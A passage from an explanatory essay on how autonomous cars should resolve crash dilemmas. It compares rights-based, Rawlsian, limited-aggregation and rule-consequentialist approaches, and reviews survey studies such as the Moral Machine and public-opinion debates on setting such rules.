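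Eggert also argues that people owe it to one another to leave moral decisions to agents who can want to do the right thing, and cars can't. This is a reason not to let cars decide whom to harm, but it isn't always decisive, because self-driving cars might prevent many deaths. She leaves open how to weigh this duty against the deaths they might prevent.

Pushing the man off the footbridge may be wrong partly because the pusher is willing to use him as a tool. A robot has no such attitude, so on this view it might do nothing wrong by pushing him. To avoid that conclusion, Eggert suggests focusing on the rights of the people who might be harmed. A rule for cars could forbid steering at anyone who was not already in danger, whatever the planner's purpose. Engineers could test this rule without deciding what a car "intends".

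They would still need to define who was already in danger, since a planner selects the car's path even when the car stays in its lane. One option is to use the path the car was following before the emergency, although Coca-Vila's escape lane case shows that this can be too simple. The children in that case were not on the car's path, but they were playing where a car without brakes was supposed to go.

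### What would everyone at risk agree to?

Rights protect people against certain treatment even if that treatment benefits others. Another approach is to ask which rule everyone would accept before knowing who would be in danger. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) takes this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles self-interested people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. Leben accepts Rawls's assumption that they would choose **maximin**, picking the option whose worst result is least bad.

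His algorithm applies maximin to each person's chance of survival. In this example, which uses invented figures, the car can either stay in its lane or swerve into a barrier and slide along the pavement.

| | Passenger | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Swerve | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 1.1 |

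A planner that minimised expected deaths would stay in its lane and very probably kill pedestrian A. Leben's algorithm would swerve, because swerving raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 60%. Many people might accept 0.2 more expected deaths to give everyone a reasonable chance.

Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that there is reason to reject this answer. The algorithm can go badly wrong. Suppose that if the car stays in its lane, one person has a 1% chance of surviving and 20 others are safe. If it swerves, all 21 have a 2% chance of surviving. The algorithm would swerve, which raises the lowest chance of survival by one percentage point but leads to almost 20 more expected deaths.

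Self-interested people would not agree to that. Someone equally likely to be any of the 21 would have a 95% chance of surviving if the car stayed in its lane and a 2% chance if it swerved. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to Rawls, arguing that people who do not know their position should choose the rule with the best average result, which in this case means the fewest deaths.

Rawls could answer that maximin is for choices in which people have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in each position. That may describe the choice between whole societies, but when a car has to decide, the number of people in danger is known. Rawls wrote in 1974 that he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat her patients.

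Leben defends maximin more broadly in *Ethics for Robots*. He argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, and that designers should judge an algorithm by how well it solves that problem. This is a good reason to give everyone some protection, because people have little reason to cooperate with a system that sacrifices them easily, but it does not require maximin. A rule that guaranteed each person a minimum chance of survival where possible, and otherwise minimised deaths, might attract more cooperation. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly made concern for the worst off only one of several terms in their planner.

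Agreement can also play a more modest role. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) start from Rawls's later view that reasonable people in a free society hold different religious and moral views, which cannot all be true. They argue that this disagreement affects both rare dilemmas and the distribution of risk in everyday traffic. On this kind of approach, a government should justify its rules with reasons that people can accept whatever their religion or moral theory. A rule that gave priority to members of one faith would fail this test. But several rules might pass, including a maximin rule and a rule to minimise deaths, so the government would need a fair procedure for choosing between them.

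### Claims too small to count

Coca-Vila's refusal to add up even lives seems too strict, while a planner that adds up everything would let a cyclist die if that saved enough people a few minutes each. Limited aggregation is a compromise between the two. Its best-known defenders include the philosophers Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve. On this view, many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough compared with it. Saving a large number of people from paralysis can outweigh saving one life, but preventing headaches cannot, no matter how many people are spared.

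In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve argues that a claim is serious enough, roughly, if a person could reasonably put it before a stranger's life. A passenger who let a stranger die so that she could get home two hours earlier would be acting terribly, but many people would understand if she did it to avoid losing both legs.

In the earlier example of a stranded car holding up 200,000 people, the car would therefore have to ignore the traffic jam and protect the cyclist. It could still count lives when choosing between groups, and could accept one death to prevent many very serious injuries. That matches many people's judgements better than either a simple total or strict priority.

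Limited aggregation can rank options in a circle. Suppose a death has a weight of 100, a lost leg 30 and a broken arm 8, and a claim counts only if it has at least a quarter of the weight of the strongest competing claim. The car has three possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Harm | Sum if every injury counts |
|---|---|---|
| A | One person dies | 100 |
| B | Four people each lose a leg | 120 |
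| C | Twenty people each break an arm | 160 |

Between A and B, a lost leg is serious enough to count against a death, so the car chooses A. Between B and C, a broken arm counts against a lost leg, so it chooses B. But between A and C, a broken arm does not count against a death, so it chooses C. If all three are available, the broken arms again do not count, and the car chooses C. But if the planner fails to generate A, the car chooses B, and four people lose a leg because the planner missed a trajectory that the car would not have taken.

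Voorhoeve accepts such results because he thinks the available options can legitimately affect which claims are relevant. That may be a satisfactory answer in a philosophical discussion, but in a car it causes the same trouble as the tolerance band for small differences in risk.

In *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Patrick Tomlin pointed out another kind of inconsistency. In the example above, the car prefers B to C. Now suppose that one additional person dies on each trajectory, a different person in each case. The broken arms no longer count, because they are too minor to weigh against a death, but the lost legs still do. Trajectory B now scores 220 and C scores 100, so the car switches to C, even though the same harm was added to both trajectories. Designers could have the planner cancel out equal harms first, but computed risks are rarely exactly equal.

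It is also unclear how to apply the view to risks. In the fleet that saved a million passengers two minutes a day, each passenger faced an additional daily risk of death of 0.05 in a million. If the strength of a claim depends on the risk to each person, two minutes is serious enough to count, and the faster fleet may be acceptable. If it depends on the harm that will actually happen, the saved minutes do not count against the deaths of about 18 people a year.

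Assessing claims by risk gives the more sensible result here, since any useful fleet will eventually kill somebody. But Huemer's software update, which exposed each of a million people to a tiny risk and could be expected to injure nine of them, shows that designers also have to cap the total harm. With such a cap, limited aggregation supports both adding up small risks spread over many people and giving priority to someone who faces a grave risk. It does not determine exactly when to do which.

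### Fixed rules that have better results

Consequentialists can support an exception rule without accepting any limit on adding up harms. Rule consequentialism is the view that people should follow the set of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. R. M. Hare defended a similar position in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of thought. He argued that people should follow simple rules in everyday life, when they are short of time and biased towards themselves, but should choose those rules by their consequences when they can think calmly and have good information. He thought only an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no biases could do without rules.

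A car can misinterpret what its sensors detect, though it might seem closer to the archangel than a human driver is because it does not panic and has no interest in saving itself. Even a perfect calculator could have reasons to follow rules, because other people have to predict what it will do.

A rule consequentialist could support a ban on driving onto an occupied pavement. If pedestrians know that no car will deliberately mount the pavement, they do not need to watch every passing car. The ban also protects them if the software wrongly detects an emergency.

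Suppose that once in 10 million trips, mounting the pavement would save two people in the road and kill one pedestrian. Suppose also that once in a million trips, the software wrongly detects such an emergency, and mounting the pavement then has a 20% chance of killing somebody. Over 10 million trips, cars that mounted the pavement whenever they detected an emergency would save a net one life in the real emergency but kill an average of two people in ten false alarms. The ban on mounting the pavement would therefore prevent an average of one death overall.

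A planner with an accurate estimate of its own error rate would not need the ban, because it would calculate that only one in 11 alarms is real and stay on the road. The ban helps most when a planner is overconfident, or when other people change their behaviour because they can rely on the ban.

Whether fixed rules are also harder to exploit, as is sometimes claimed, depends on the rule. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They could do this because they knew the cars would stop. By contrast, nobody can exploit a ban on mounting the pavement to make a car drive at pedestrians.

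J. J. C. Smart accused rule consequentialists of "rule worship". If they care about a rule only for its results, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would plainly do more good. But if the car may break the rule whenever its calculation favours doing so, the rule no longer constrains it.

Brad Hooker (not the John Hooker who works with Kim) offers a compromise in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), arguing that the best set of rules would include one requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. Suppose designers let the car mount the pavement only if the expected number of lives saved is at least ten times the expected number lost. With the error rates above, an alarm about two people in the road would not be enough, because mounting the pavement would save about 0.18 lives on average and lose about 0.27. If the alarm were about 50 people, the car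 could mount the pavement, because doing so would save about 4.5 lives on average.

That seems better than a rule with no exceptions. But the car should not create smaller exceptions for itself. If crash records show that the ban repeatedly leads to deaths, designers and regulators can change it for all cars and tell the public. The car would follow the rules, and people would do what Hare called critical thinking.

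### How people ordinarily judge

People usually judge an action by more than just rights or just results. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljevic, 2020) proposes basing cars' decisions on the agent-deed-consequence model of moral judgement. Under this model, people intuitively rate the person who acts, the action itself and its outcome as positive or negative, then combine the three ratings. They also consider how high the stakes are. If a well-meaning driver crosses a solid line and saves a child, the good intention and good outcome can make up for the broken rule.

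The three evaluations correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Dubljevic says a study of 152 professional philosophers and 1,314 people with no training in ethics supports the model. He wants cars to follow traffic law, limit the number of people hurt, and use labels to distinguish people who behave normally from dangerous attackers. These labels would work like the military systems that identify aircraft as friends or enemies. He does not want cars to have real moral understanding.

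His main example is a terrorist attack. Five terrorists drive a truck into pedestrians and then head straight for autonomous cars. A car that minimises deaths in each collision would hit one pedestrian rather than a truck with five people in it. A selfish car would also hit the pedestrian, since that would do less damage to the car. The terrorists could therefore use the cars' software to kill more people. In a real attack in Nice in 2016, a man drove a truck into a crowd, killing 86 people and injuring 458.

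Under Dubljevic's proposal, the cars would detect that the truck was repeatedly hitting people and label it hostile. Cars with passengers would no longer count the five terrorists when comparing lives. Empty cars could block the road to stop the truck, because preventing further deaths matters more than keeping traffic moving.

A planner that minimizes total deaths could still make the right choice in this example if it looked far enough ahead. If the truck would kill ten more people unless somebody stopped it, swerving into the pedestrian would lead to 11 deaths and hitting the truck to five, so the planner would hit the truck. Real planners look only a few seconds ahead, so part of the problem is that they leave out later deaths. But if the attack was about to end anyway, a planner that counted only deaths would still kill the pedestrian to save the five attackers, and most people would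 think that wrong. To avoid it, the designers would need a rule about attackers or a lower weight for their lives.

Either would be dangerous if the car made a mistake. A driver who has had a stroke may at first look like an attacker, and a hacker could label an innocent vehicle as hostile. The designers would need strong evidence of deliberate violence before letting a car ignore anyone's life. Blocking the road at low speed would be safer than a deliberate collision.

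A more basic objection is that the model describes how people judge, not how they should. Dubljevic replies that facts about human beings matter to ethics because, as Kant held, nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He adds that critics must show what is wrong with the model, since it includes the intuitions behind three major moral theories.

This reply is only partly convincing. The principle rules out impossible demands, but people can make biased judgements too. Kim and colleagues warn against inferring what is right solely from what people prefer. If a society valued members of a minority less, a car that copied its preferences would too. Leaving ethnicity out of the survey would be a moral choice that the survey could not justify. Leben similarly argues that engineers should work directly on the problem of cooperation rather than simulate the psychology that evolved to solve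 it.

Ordinary judgement is better used to check rules that are justified on other grounds. Dubljevic's model also supports exception rules less than it might seem to, because it lets a good intention and a good outcome outweigh a bad deed. It can even justify breaking a rule in minor cases. In another of his examples, a freight vehicle has broken down on a country road with a no-passing line. Cars using the model could cross the line if this would not hurt anybody, instead of waiting behind the vehicle indefinitely.

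### Rules that have more than one justification

People who disagree about the reasons can still support the same rule. The table shows which of the arguments above support each of six possible rules. "Partly" means that an argument supports the rule only in some cases or as a rule of thumb. "Agreement" refers to Leben's version of the idea.

| Rule | Rights | Agreement | Limited aggregation | Consequences | Ordinary judgement |
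|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not put anyone in grave danger for many small gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Do not steer at an uninvolved person to save others | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Let people who caused the danger bear more of it | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| In a disaster, let numbers override other rules | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Always improve the worst-placed person's chances first | No | Yes | No | No | No |
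| Never count lives | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The rule against trading grave danger for small gains has the broadest support. Even a consequentialist could accept it as a rule of thumb, since a planner that sacrifices someone's life to save other people a few minutes may well have the wrong weights or a faulty prediction. But none of the arguments shows how serious a danger must be to count as grave.

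Two arguments support a rule protecting uninvolved people, which also appears in the German code. One is that they have a right to protection, and the other is that the rule makes cars more predictable. These arguments lead to different versions of the rule. If the reason is a right, the car should not endanger one uninvolved person even to save 50 others, but if the reason is predictability, the rule can have an exception for disasters. Leben's algorithm would give uninvolved people no special protection, because it considers only everyone's chances of survival, not who was already in danger.

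Designers should be more cautious about rules that put more of the risk on people who caused the danger. Arguments from rights and ordinary judgement both support such rules, but they rely on different ideas of responsibility. Coca-Vila would let a car kill ten people because they crossed the road carelessly, while Dubljevic's example concerns people who are trying to commit murder. The case for such a rule is much stronger for attackers than for careless pedestrians, and a car can seldom tell within a second or two how much someone is to blame.

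The last two rules in the table each depend on a single disputed argument. Maximin depends on people being so cautious that they would accept almost 20 additional deaths to improve one person's chance from 1% to 2%. The ban on counting lives follows from Coca-Vila's view of rights but not from Wright's, which would allow designers to minimise harm where legal duties conflict. A legislature that adopted either rule would be taking a side in a philosophical dispute and would have to justify that choice to the people put at greater risk.

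## Do people judge driving dilemmas by rules or by totals?

People who think a car should protect its passenger may hold an exception rule, under which no number of pedestrians could justify sacrificing the passenger. Or they may give the passenger's life extra weight when adding up the lives at stake. Both views can lead to the same answer in a single dilemma. To tell them apart, psychologists can repeat the dilemma with more and more pedestrians.

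### A test with a rising exchange rate

Suppose a car must kill either its passenger or a group of pedestrians, and a researcher repeatedly asks participants whom it should save, making the group larger each time. A participant who weighs lives and counts the passenger as w pedestrians will sacrifice the passenger once the group has more than w people. A participant who follows a strict rule will give the same answer however large the group gets. The table shows whom four invented participants would save.

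| Participant | 1 pedestrian | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the passenger as 1.5 pedestrians | passenger | pedestrians | pedestrians | pedestrians | pedestrians |
| Counts the passenger as 8 pedestrians | passenger | passenger | passenger | pedestrians | pedestrians |
| Always protects the passenger | passenger | passenger | passenger | passenger | passenger |
| Protects the passenger unless 50 or more would die | passenger | passenger | passenger | passenger | pedestrians |

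A study can only test groups up to some size, so a participant who never switches may just give the passenger a weight larger than the biggest group tested. A rule with an exception for disasters can also look like a high weight. With one passenger, the last participant in the table answers exactly like someone who counts the passenger as 49.5 pedestrians. A researcher could tell the two apart by putting a second passenger in the car. The person who weighs lives would then switch at 100 pedestrians, while the person with the rule would still switch at 50.

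The researcher could also reduce the risk of the more important harm. In the van case, anyone who puts injury strictly before property should accept 30,000 euros of damage to remove a one-in-a-million chance of injury. A participant who refuses is either weighing injury against property or applying a threshold.

### One passenger against many pedestrians

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran a test of this kind in 2015, as part of six online surveys with 1,928 American participants. In one survey, 451 people judged dilemmas in which killing the passenger would save between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number saved, to about the same level as in a separate survey of 182 people, where 76% approved of the sacrifice to save ten pedestrians. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*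 reprints their 2016 paper with annotations.

About half of the participants therefore seem to have based their choice on the number of pedestrians. At most about a quarter could have held a strict rule protecting the passenger, and some of them may just have given the passenger's life a very high weight. The 23% who would sacrifice the passenger for a single pedestrian may put pedestrians first whatever the numbers, but the researchers would have had to add passengers to find out.

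In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked 325 people, with an average age of 24, to imagine themselves as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Each participant judged 16 dilemmas with one, two, five or ten pedestrians in the car's path, and had up to 15 seconds for each. Participants were more willing to sacrifice the passenger when there were more pedestrians. Those who imagined themselves in the car were always the least willing, but across the experiments a majority in every role preferred saving several other people to saving themselves.

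Using a method that hides each person's answer, Mayer and colleagues also tested whether people gave unselfish answers only to look good, and found no sign of this. The results are consistent with people adding up the lives at stake but giving their own extra weight. A planner could not simply use that weight, because it depends on whether people imagine themselves in the car or in front of it.

People also answer differently when asked about buying a car. In another of the 2016 paper's surveys, 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, such as a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers for the greater good as fairly moral. But on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a family member was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. In a survey of 376 people, average support for legally requiring such sacrifices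 stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when a sacrifice would save ten people. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that such a law could cause more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

The purchases were hypothetical, the participants earned 25 cents for taking part, and even the protective car scored only 50. A preference for buying that car is also not evidence of a moral rule, because someone can think a sacrifice is right and still not want to make it themselves.

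### The Moral Machine

The largest study of driving dilemmas, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, a player saw 13 accidents in which a car would kill one of two groups, and chose the preferable outcome. The groups could differ in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or not. Each choice also determined whether the car stayed on course or swerved.

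For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely players were to spare characters with one feature than characters with the opposite one, averaged over all other differences. For age, the difference in probability was 0.49. Since one group always survived, this means players spared the younger group in about 75% of choices and the older group in about 25%. The table gives the effects listed in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), with shares of choices calculated in the same way.

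| Preference | Effect | Choices that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | about 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | about 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | about 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | about 68% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | about 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | about 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | about 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | about 55% |
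| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | about 53% |

If every player had followed a strict rule of saving people before pets, the effect for people over pets would have been 1 rather than 0.58. But 0.58 does not prove that players were weighing people against pets. The average would be the same if everyone spared the people 79% of the time, or if 58% of players always spared them and the other 42% chose at random. The game also did not test high exchange rates, because one group had at most four more members than the other. It is therefore good at ranking considerations by strength but poor at showing whether any of them is absolute.

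Players' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. Countries differed more, with the preference for sparing the young, for example, much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

Awad and colleagues point out that the preference for people over pets agrees with the German code, but the preference for the young conflicts with its ban on using personal features such as age. They do not think governments have to follow public opinion, but they expect a strong backlash when a car that doesn't favor the young kills children.

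### When people can ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine gives players no way to say that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the game's forced choices produce much of players' apparent preference for treating people unequally.

In one study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered direct questions about how to program cars. Some had to choose which of two groups the car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The others could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

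The equality option was flawed because it was the only one that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore surveyed another 843 Americans and gave them a third option in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Paulo and colleagues report the figures for age and numbers from the supplementary material.

| Group saved | Forced choice | With "treat equally" | With the reworded option |
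|---|---|---|---|
| Children rather than elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% (77.3% equal) | 38.8% (61.1% equal) |
| More people rather than fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% (39.7% equal) | 81.6% (17.9% equal) |

Even with the new wording, most people wanted the car to ignore age, and most still wanted it to count lives. In a third study, 993 people chose between two cars. One used only features of the situation, such as how many people were in each group, and the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. Most participants thus seem to want the car to count people, with an exception rule against using who they are.

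Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that wording matters in this method too, and that nobody had tried describing the equal option as a car that kills children and elderly people "indiscriminately". They also published more data from the Moral Machine, where players could set a slider for each factor after the game, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users who did so, the preferences for sparing people over pets, larger groups, the young and the lawful stayed strong, but the most common answer on social status was now equal treatment.

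The sliders are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Each one started at a position estimated from the player's own earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that players did not want to contradict themselves. The equality option is also unclear. It could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random, and a car that chose at random between one person and five would kill the five half the time. Hardly anyone in the forced-choice group wanted to save fewer people, so many of the 17.9% who chose equality over numbers may not have meant random choice.

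### One scale of value

If people decide by totals, a researcher should be able to give every possible victim a number and predict people's choices from these numbers alone. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car that was about to hit one of two obstacles, which could be objects, animals or humans. The driver chose which one to spare.

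The researchers fitted a statistical model, logistic regression, which in its simplest form gives each obstacle a value v and predicts

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

If a child had a value of 5 and a dog 2 (invented figures), the model would predict that drivers spare the child 95% of the time. If the choice were between the dog and a goat with a value of 1.5, it would predict that they spare the dog 62% of the time. According to the conference abstract in *ECEM 2017* (2017), simple single-scale models like this one described people's choices well. Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent, which the researchers see as a reason for leaving such decisions to software.

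The experiment did not test whether people add up values. Each choice was between one obstacle and another, so no driver had to compare a person with 20 dogs. The choices of someone who puts people strictly before animals, and animals before objects, would also fit on a single scale if the gaps between the groups were wide enough. A small number of fixed options can always be given scores that preserve a strict order, as with the rulebook that Veer and colleagues turned into a sum.

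The Moral Machine data allow a better comparison, because the size and make-up of the groups varied. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used them in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). The factors have more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations, too many to test by hand, so they first trained a machine-learning model to predict the choices as accurately as possible. They then looked for cases in which a simpler, readable model disagreed with these predictions. This works better than comparing the simple model with individual answers, which contain a lot of random variation.

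Adding deontological principles about features such as age and sex made the readable model predict choices better than summing values for the individual characters alone. But these principles are not strict priorities. In a model of this kind, a principle adds a fixed amount to one side's score, and enough lives on the other side can outweigh it. If saving the young were worth three points and each extra life two, an older group with two more members would win by four points to three.

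### Risk of injury in place of certain death

Real planners deal with probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments that varied the risk of serious injury. American participants programmed a simulated car to either hit a wall, endangering themselves, or drive on towards five pedestrians.

In the first experiment, 94 people made this choice when the risk was the same for the driver and each pedestrian, at levels from 10% to 90%. Participants chose to hit the wall less often as the risk rose, although at every level this would lead to a fifth as many expected injuries. Someone who only minimised expected harm would always have chosen the wall, so participants were considering more than the ratio of injuries between the two sides. They may have followed a threshold rule, with a limit on how much danger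 they would accept for others. They may also have given their own safety more weight as the danger became more serious.

A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately. Participants were more willing to hit the wall when the pedestrians' risk was higher, and less willing when their own risk was higher.

The third experiment comes closest to the test with a rising exchange rate. In it, 111 people chose what the car should do at each of five levels of risk to themselves. They could tell it always to hit the wall, always to drive towards the pedestrians, or to switch to the wall once the pedestrians' risk passed a level they chose. De Melo and colleagues counted "always wall" as a switching point of 0% and "always pedestrians" as 100%. The average switching point rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it. Someone who minimised expected injuries and faced a 50% risk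 would switch when each pedestrian's risk passed 10%, because the risks to the five pedestrians would then add up to more than 50%.

de Melo and colleagues conclude that people weigh costs and benefits and do not apply simple rules. The average alone cannot support this. If 100 people faced a 50% risk, an average switching point of 35% could mean that all of them chose 35%. It could also mean that 65 always chose the wall and 35 always chose the pedestrians. Better evidence comes from the fixed options themselves. People chose "always wall" more often when their own risk was low, and "always pedestrians" more often when it was high. At least some of those who said "always" therefore did not hold a rule that applied whatever the danger to themselves.

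Before choosing, the 200 participants in the fourth experiment were told what other people had chosen. Those who heard that most others had picked the wall were more likely to pick it. But many picked the wall even when told that most others had chosen selfishly, contrary to Gogoll and Müller's expectation that everybody would end up with a selfish setting. This is only a modest objection to their argument, because the other players were a computer script and nobody risked a real injury.

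Krügel and Uhl's German survey was even less like the trolley problem. Participants used interactive pictures to show how a car should drive in various traffic situations. They accepted some risk to benefit others, and their answers differed significantly from what the car would do if it only tried to avoid collisions. This also suggests that people weigh risks against benefits, though people who accept a small risk might still refuse a large one.

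### Trading lives for money

People seem most likely to apply strict rules when they find the comparison itself offensive, as many do when somebody puts a price on a life. Psychologists call such a comparison a **taboo trade-off**. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) looked for these taboos in transport policy in *Taboo trade-off aversion*. Respondents supported or opposed national infrastructure plans that would each raise or lower an annual car tax by 300 euros, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, and yearly non-fatal injuries by 100 and deaths by five.

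The usual model of such choices adds up the effects of a plan, each with its own weight. Chorus and colleagues subtracted a penalty for the act of trading:

V = Σ β(k) · x(k) − τ · T

Here x(k) is the size of effect k, β(k) is its weight, and τ is the penalty. T is 1 if the plan gains something like money or time at the cost of lives or health, and 0 otherwise. People are more likely to support a plan with a higher V. If people only disliked deaths, a larger weight on deaths would be enough to explain their choices, and τ would be zero. Chorus and colleagues found a significant penalty, so on average their respondents also objected to the exchange itself.

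This penalty lies between a weight and a strict rule. In the van case, with an injury priced at 2 million euros, swerving costs 20,000 euros and braking 32,000, so the car swerves. If the designers added a penalty of 20,000 euros for endangering someone to save property, swerving would cost 40,000 and the car would brake. But if the van held machinery worth ten million euros, the car would swerve despite the penalty, whereas a strict rule would protect the pedestrian in both cases. A fixed penalty matters most when the sums at stake are small and hardly at all when they are very large.

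A taboo can also lead to circular choices. *A Taboo Trade Off model for Discrete Choice Analysis* allows for a person who will trade travel time against non-fatal accidents, and non-fatal accidents against fatal ones, but hesitates to trade travel time against deaths. Limited aggregation produces a very similar circle with broken arms, lost legs and a death. Ordinary people may therefore choose as Voorhoeve's theory describes, even where it leads to circular choices.

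More recently, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind on health decisions in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*. Neither study was about autonomous cars, and a voter judging a national plan may feel differently from a passenger who wants to get home. But a manufacturer that openly put a price on injuries and weighed it against repair costs should expect people to object, even if they found the price reasonable.

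### How stable are the answers?

A survey can give designers a useful exchange rate only if people answer similarly when irrelevant details of the question change. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people whether to sacrifice one passenger or one pedestrian, giving some about five seconds to answer and others up to 30. Among the 609 people in the analysis, 21.5% of the hurried group sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. Answers also varied with the role people imagined, with 22.8% sacrificing the pedestrian from the pedestrian's point of view and 32.4% from the passenger's.

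In every condition tested by Frank and colleagues, most people sacrificed the passenger to save one pedestrian. Only 23% approved of doing so in the survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. The pictures and wording may explain the difference, since Frank and colleagues showed a pedestrian at a crosswalk and made people choose between two deaths. A designer who relied on one study to decide how to weigh a passenger's life against a pedestrian's would build a car that most participants in the other would reject.

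More realistic experiments have not changed people's choices much. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written questions and found only minor shifts. But participants in virtual reality also know that nobody will die, so their choices may still differ from those they would make in a real crash.

Experts are divided too. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 people who develop, test or regulate autonomous vehicles or work on related technology. The interviewers described two dilemmas, asked what the car should do, and then tried to change each expert's mind by adding people or altering the details. Thirteen experts kept their view in both dilemmas and eight changed it in both. Eleven wavered without committing to a new answer, and six avoided the question.

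Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, and ten thought it most important to obey the rules of the road. One refused to sacrifice a person to save more, comparing it to killing a healthy person for his organs. Another said there must be some number of lives that would justify the sacrifice, but that his bar was "pretty high". The interviewers did not raise the number of lives in fixed steps, so their results cannot show how many experts hold strict rules. The results do show that experts disagree about whether to decide by rules or by totals, despite their professional experience.

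### Can public opinion settle the question?

Even a perfect survey would only show what people think. The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine useless because majorities are not necessarily right. He compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. He also argues that public morality develops slowly through history, culture and personal experience, and that quick answers in a computer game are a poor substitute.

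Surveys can also pick up prejudices that cars should not copy. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with an imagined game in which players must choose between Black and white people. The same problem could arise with age. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which 70% of people are elderly and vote to save the elderly first, which would put the younger minority at greater risk.

Paulo and colleagues nevertheless think Harris goes too far. Bonnefon, who helped to design the Moral Machine, says it was never meant to decide what cars ought to do by counting votes. Democratic governments already consider public preferences when making laws, and constitutional rights limit what a majority can demand. Governments also cannot simply leave the matter to philosophers, because research suggests that the order and wording of cases influence philosophers' moral judgements too.

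Harris is right that a majority cannot make discrimination acceptable, but that doesn't mean governments should ignore what people think. A legislature needs a way to decide which preferences may influence the rules. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose a method called **collective reflective equilibrium in practice**. It extends an idea of John Rawls, who thought people should compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and revise either until they fit. In the collective version, surveys supply the judgements, and policymakers test them against several competing ethical theories. Public opinion should have more influence where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is a broad consensus.

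Under this method, a preference for saving more lives would probably do well. It is strong in almost every study, consequentialists support it, and some rights-based views allow it when all the people are already in danger. A preference for women over men would fail because it conflicts with equal treatment and mostly disappears when people can choose to treat both equally. Age is harder, because a consequentialist might favor a child who has more years to live, while someone who thinks every life has equal value would not. Public opinion could help settle this disagreement, but people's answers about age depend heavily on how researchers ask.

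The method gives a lot of power to whoever selects the theories. Including Coca-Vila's view of rights, for example, makes saving more lives look much more controversial. Policymakers would therefore have to publish the theories they used and explain why they set a popular preference aside. They would also have to decide how to treat answers that change with the wording of the question, which are a poor basis for a rule even if many people give them.

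*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) compares public judgements with Germany's official code. In a virtual-reality experiment in Germany, 189 people had four seconds to choose a lane. They were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves, took the victims' age into account, and would drive onto a sidewalk if that saved more lives. Taking age into account conflicts with the code, and driving onto the sidewalk may too.

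Bergmann and colleagues see such a conflict as a reason to re-examine both the code and the intuitions, because neither automatically takes precedence. They also expect people's intuitions to change as they get used to autonomous cars. A government that followed public judgements would therefore have to repeat its surveys and could not rely indefinitely on answers from 2015 or 2018, when hardly anyone had ridden in such a car.

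## Do vehicles that follow priority rules drive better than those that follow one score?

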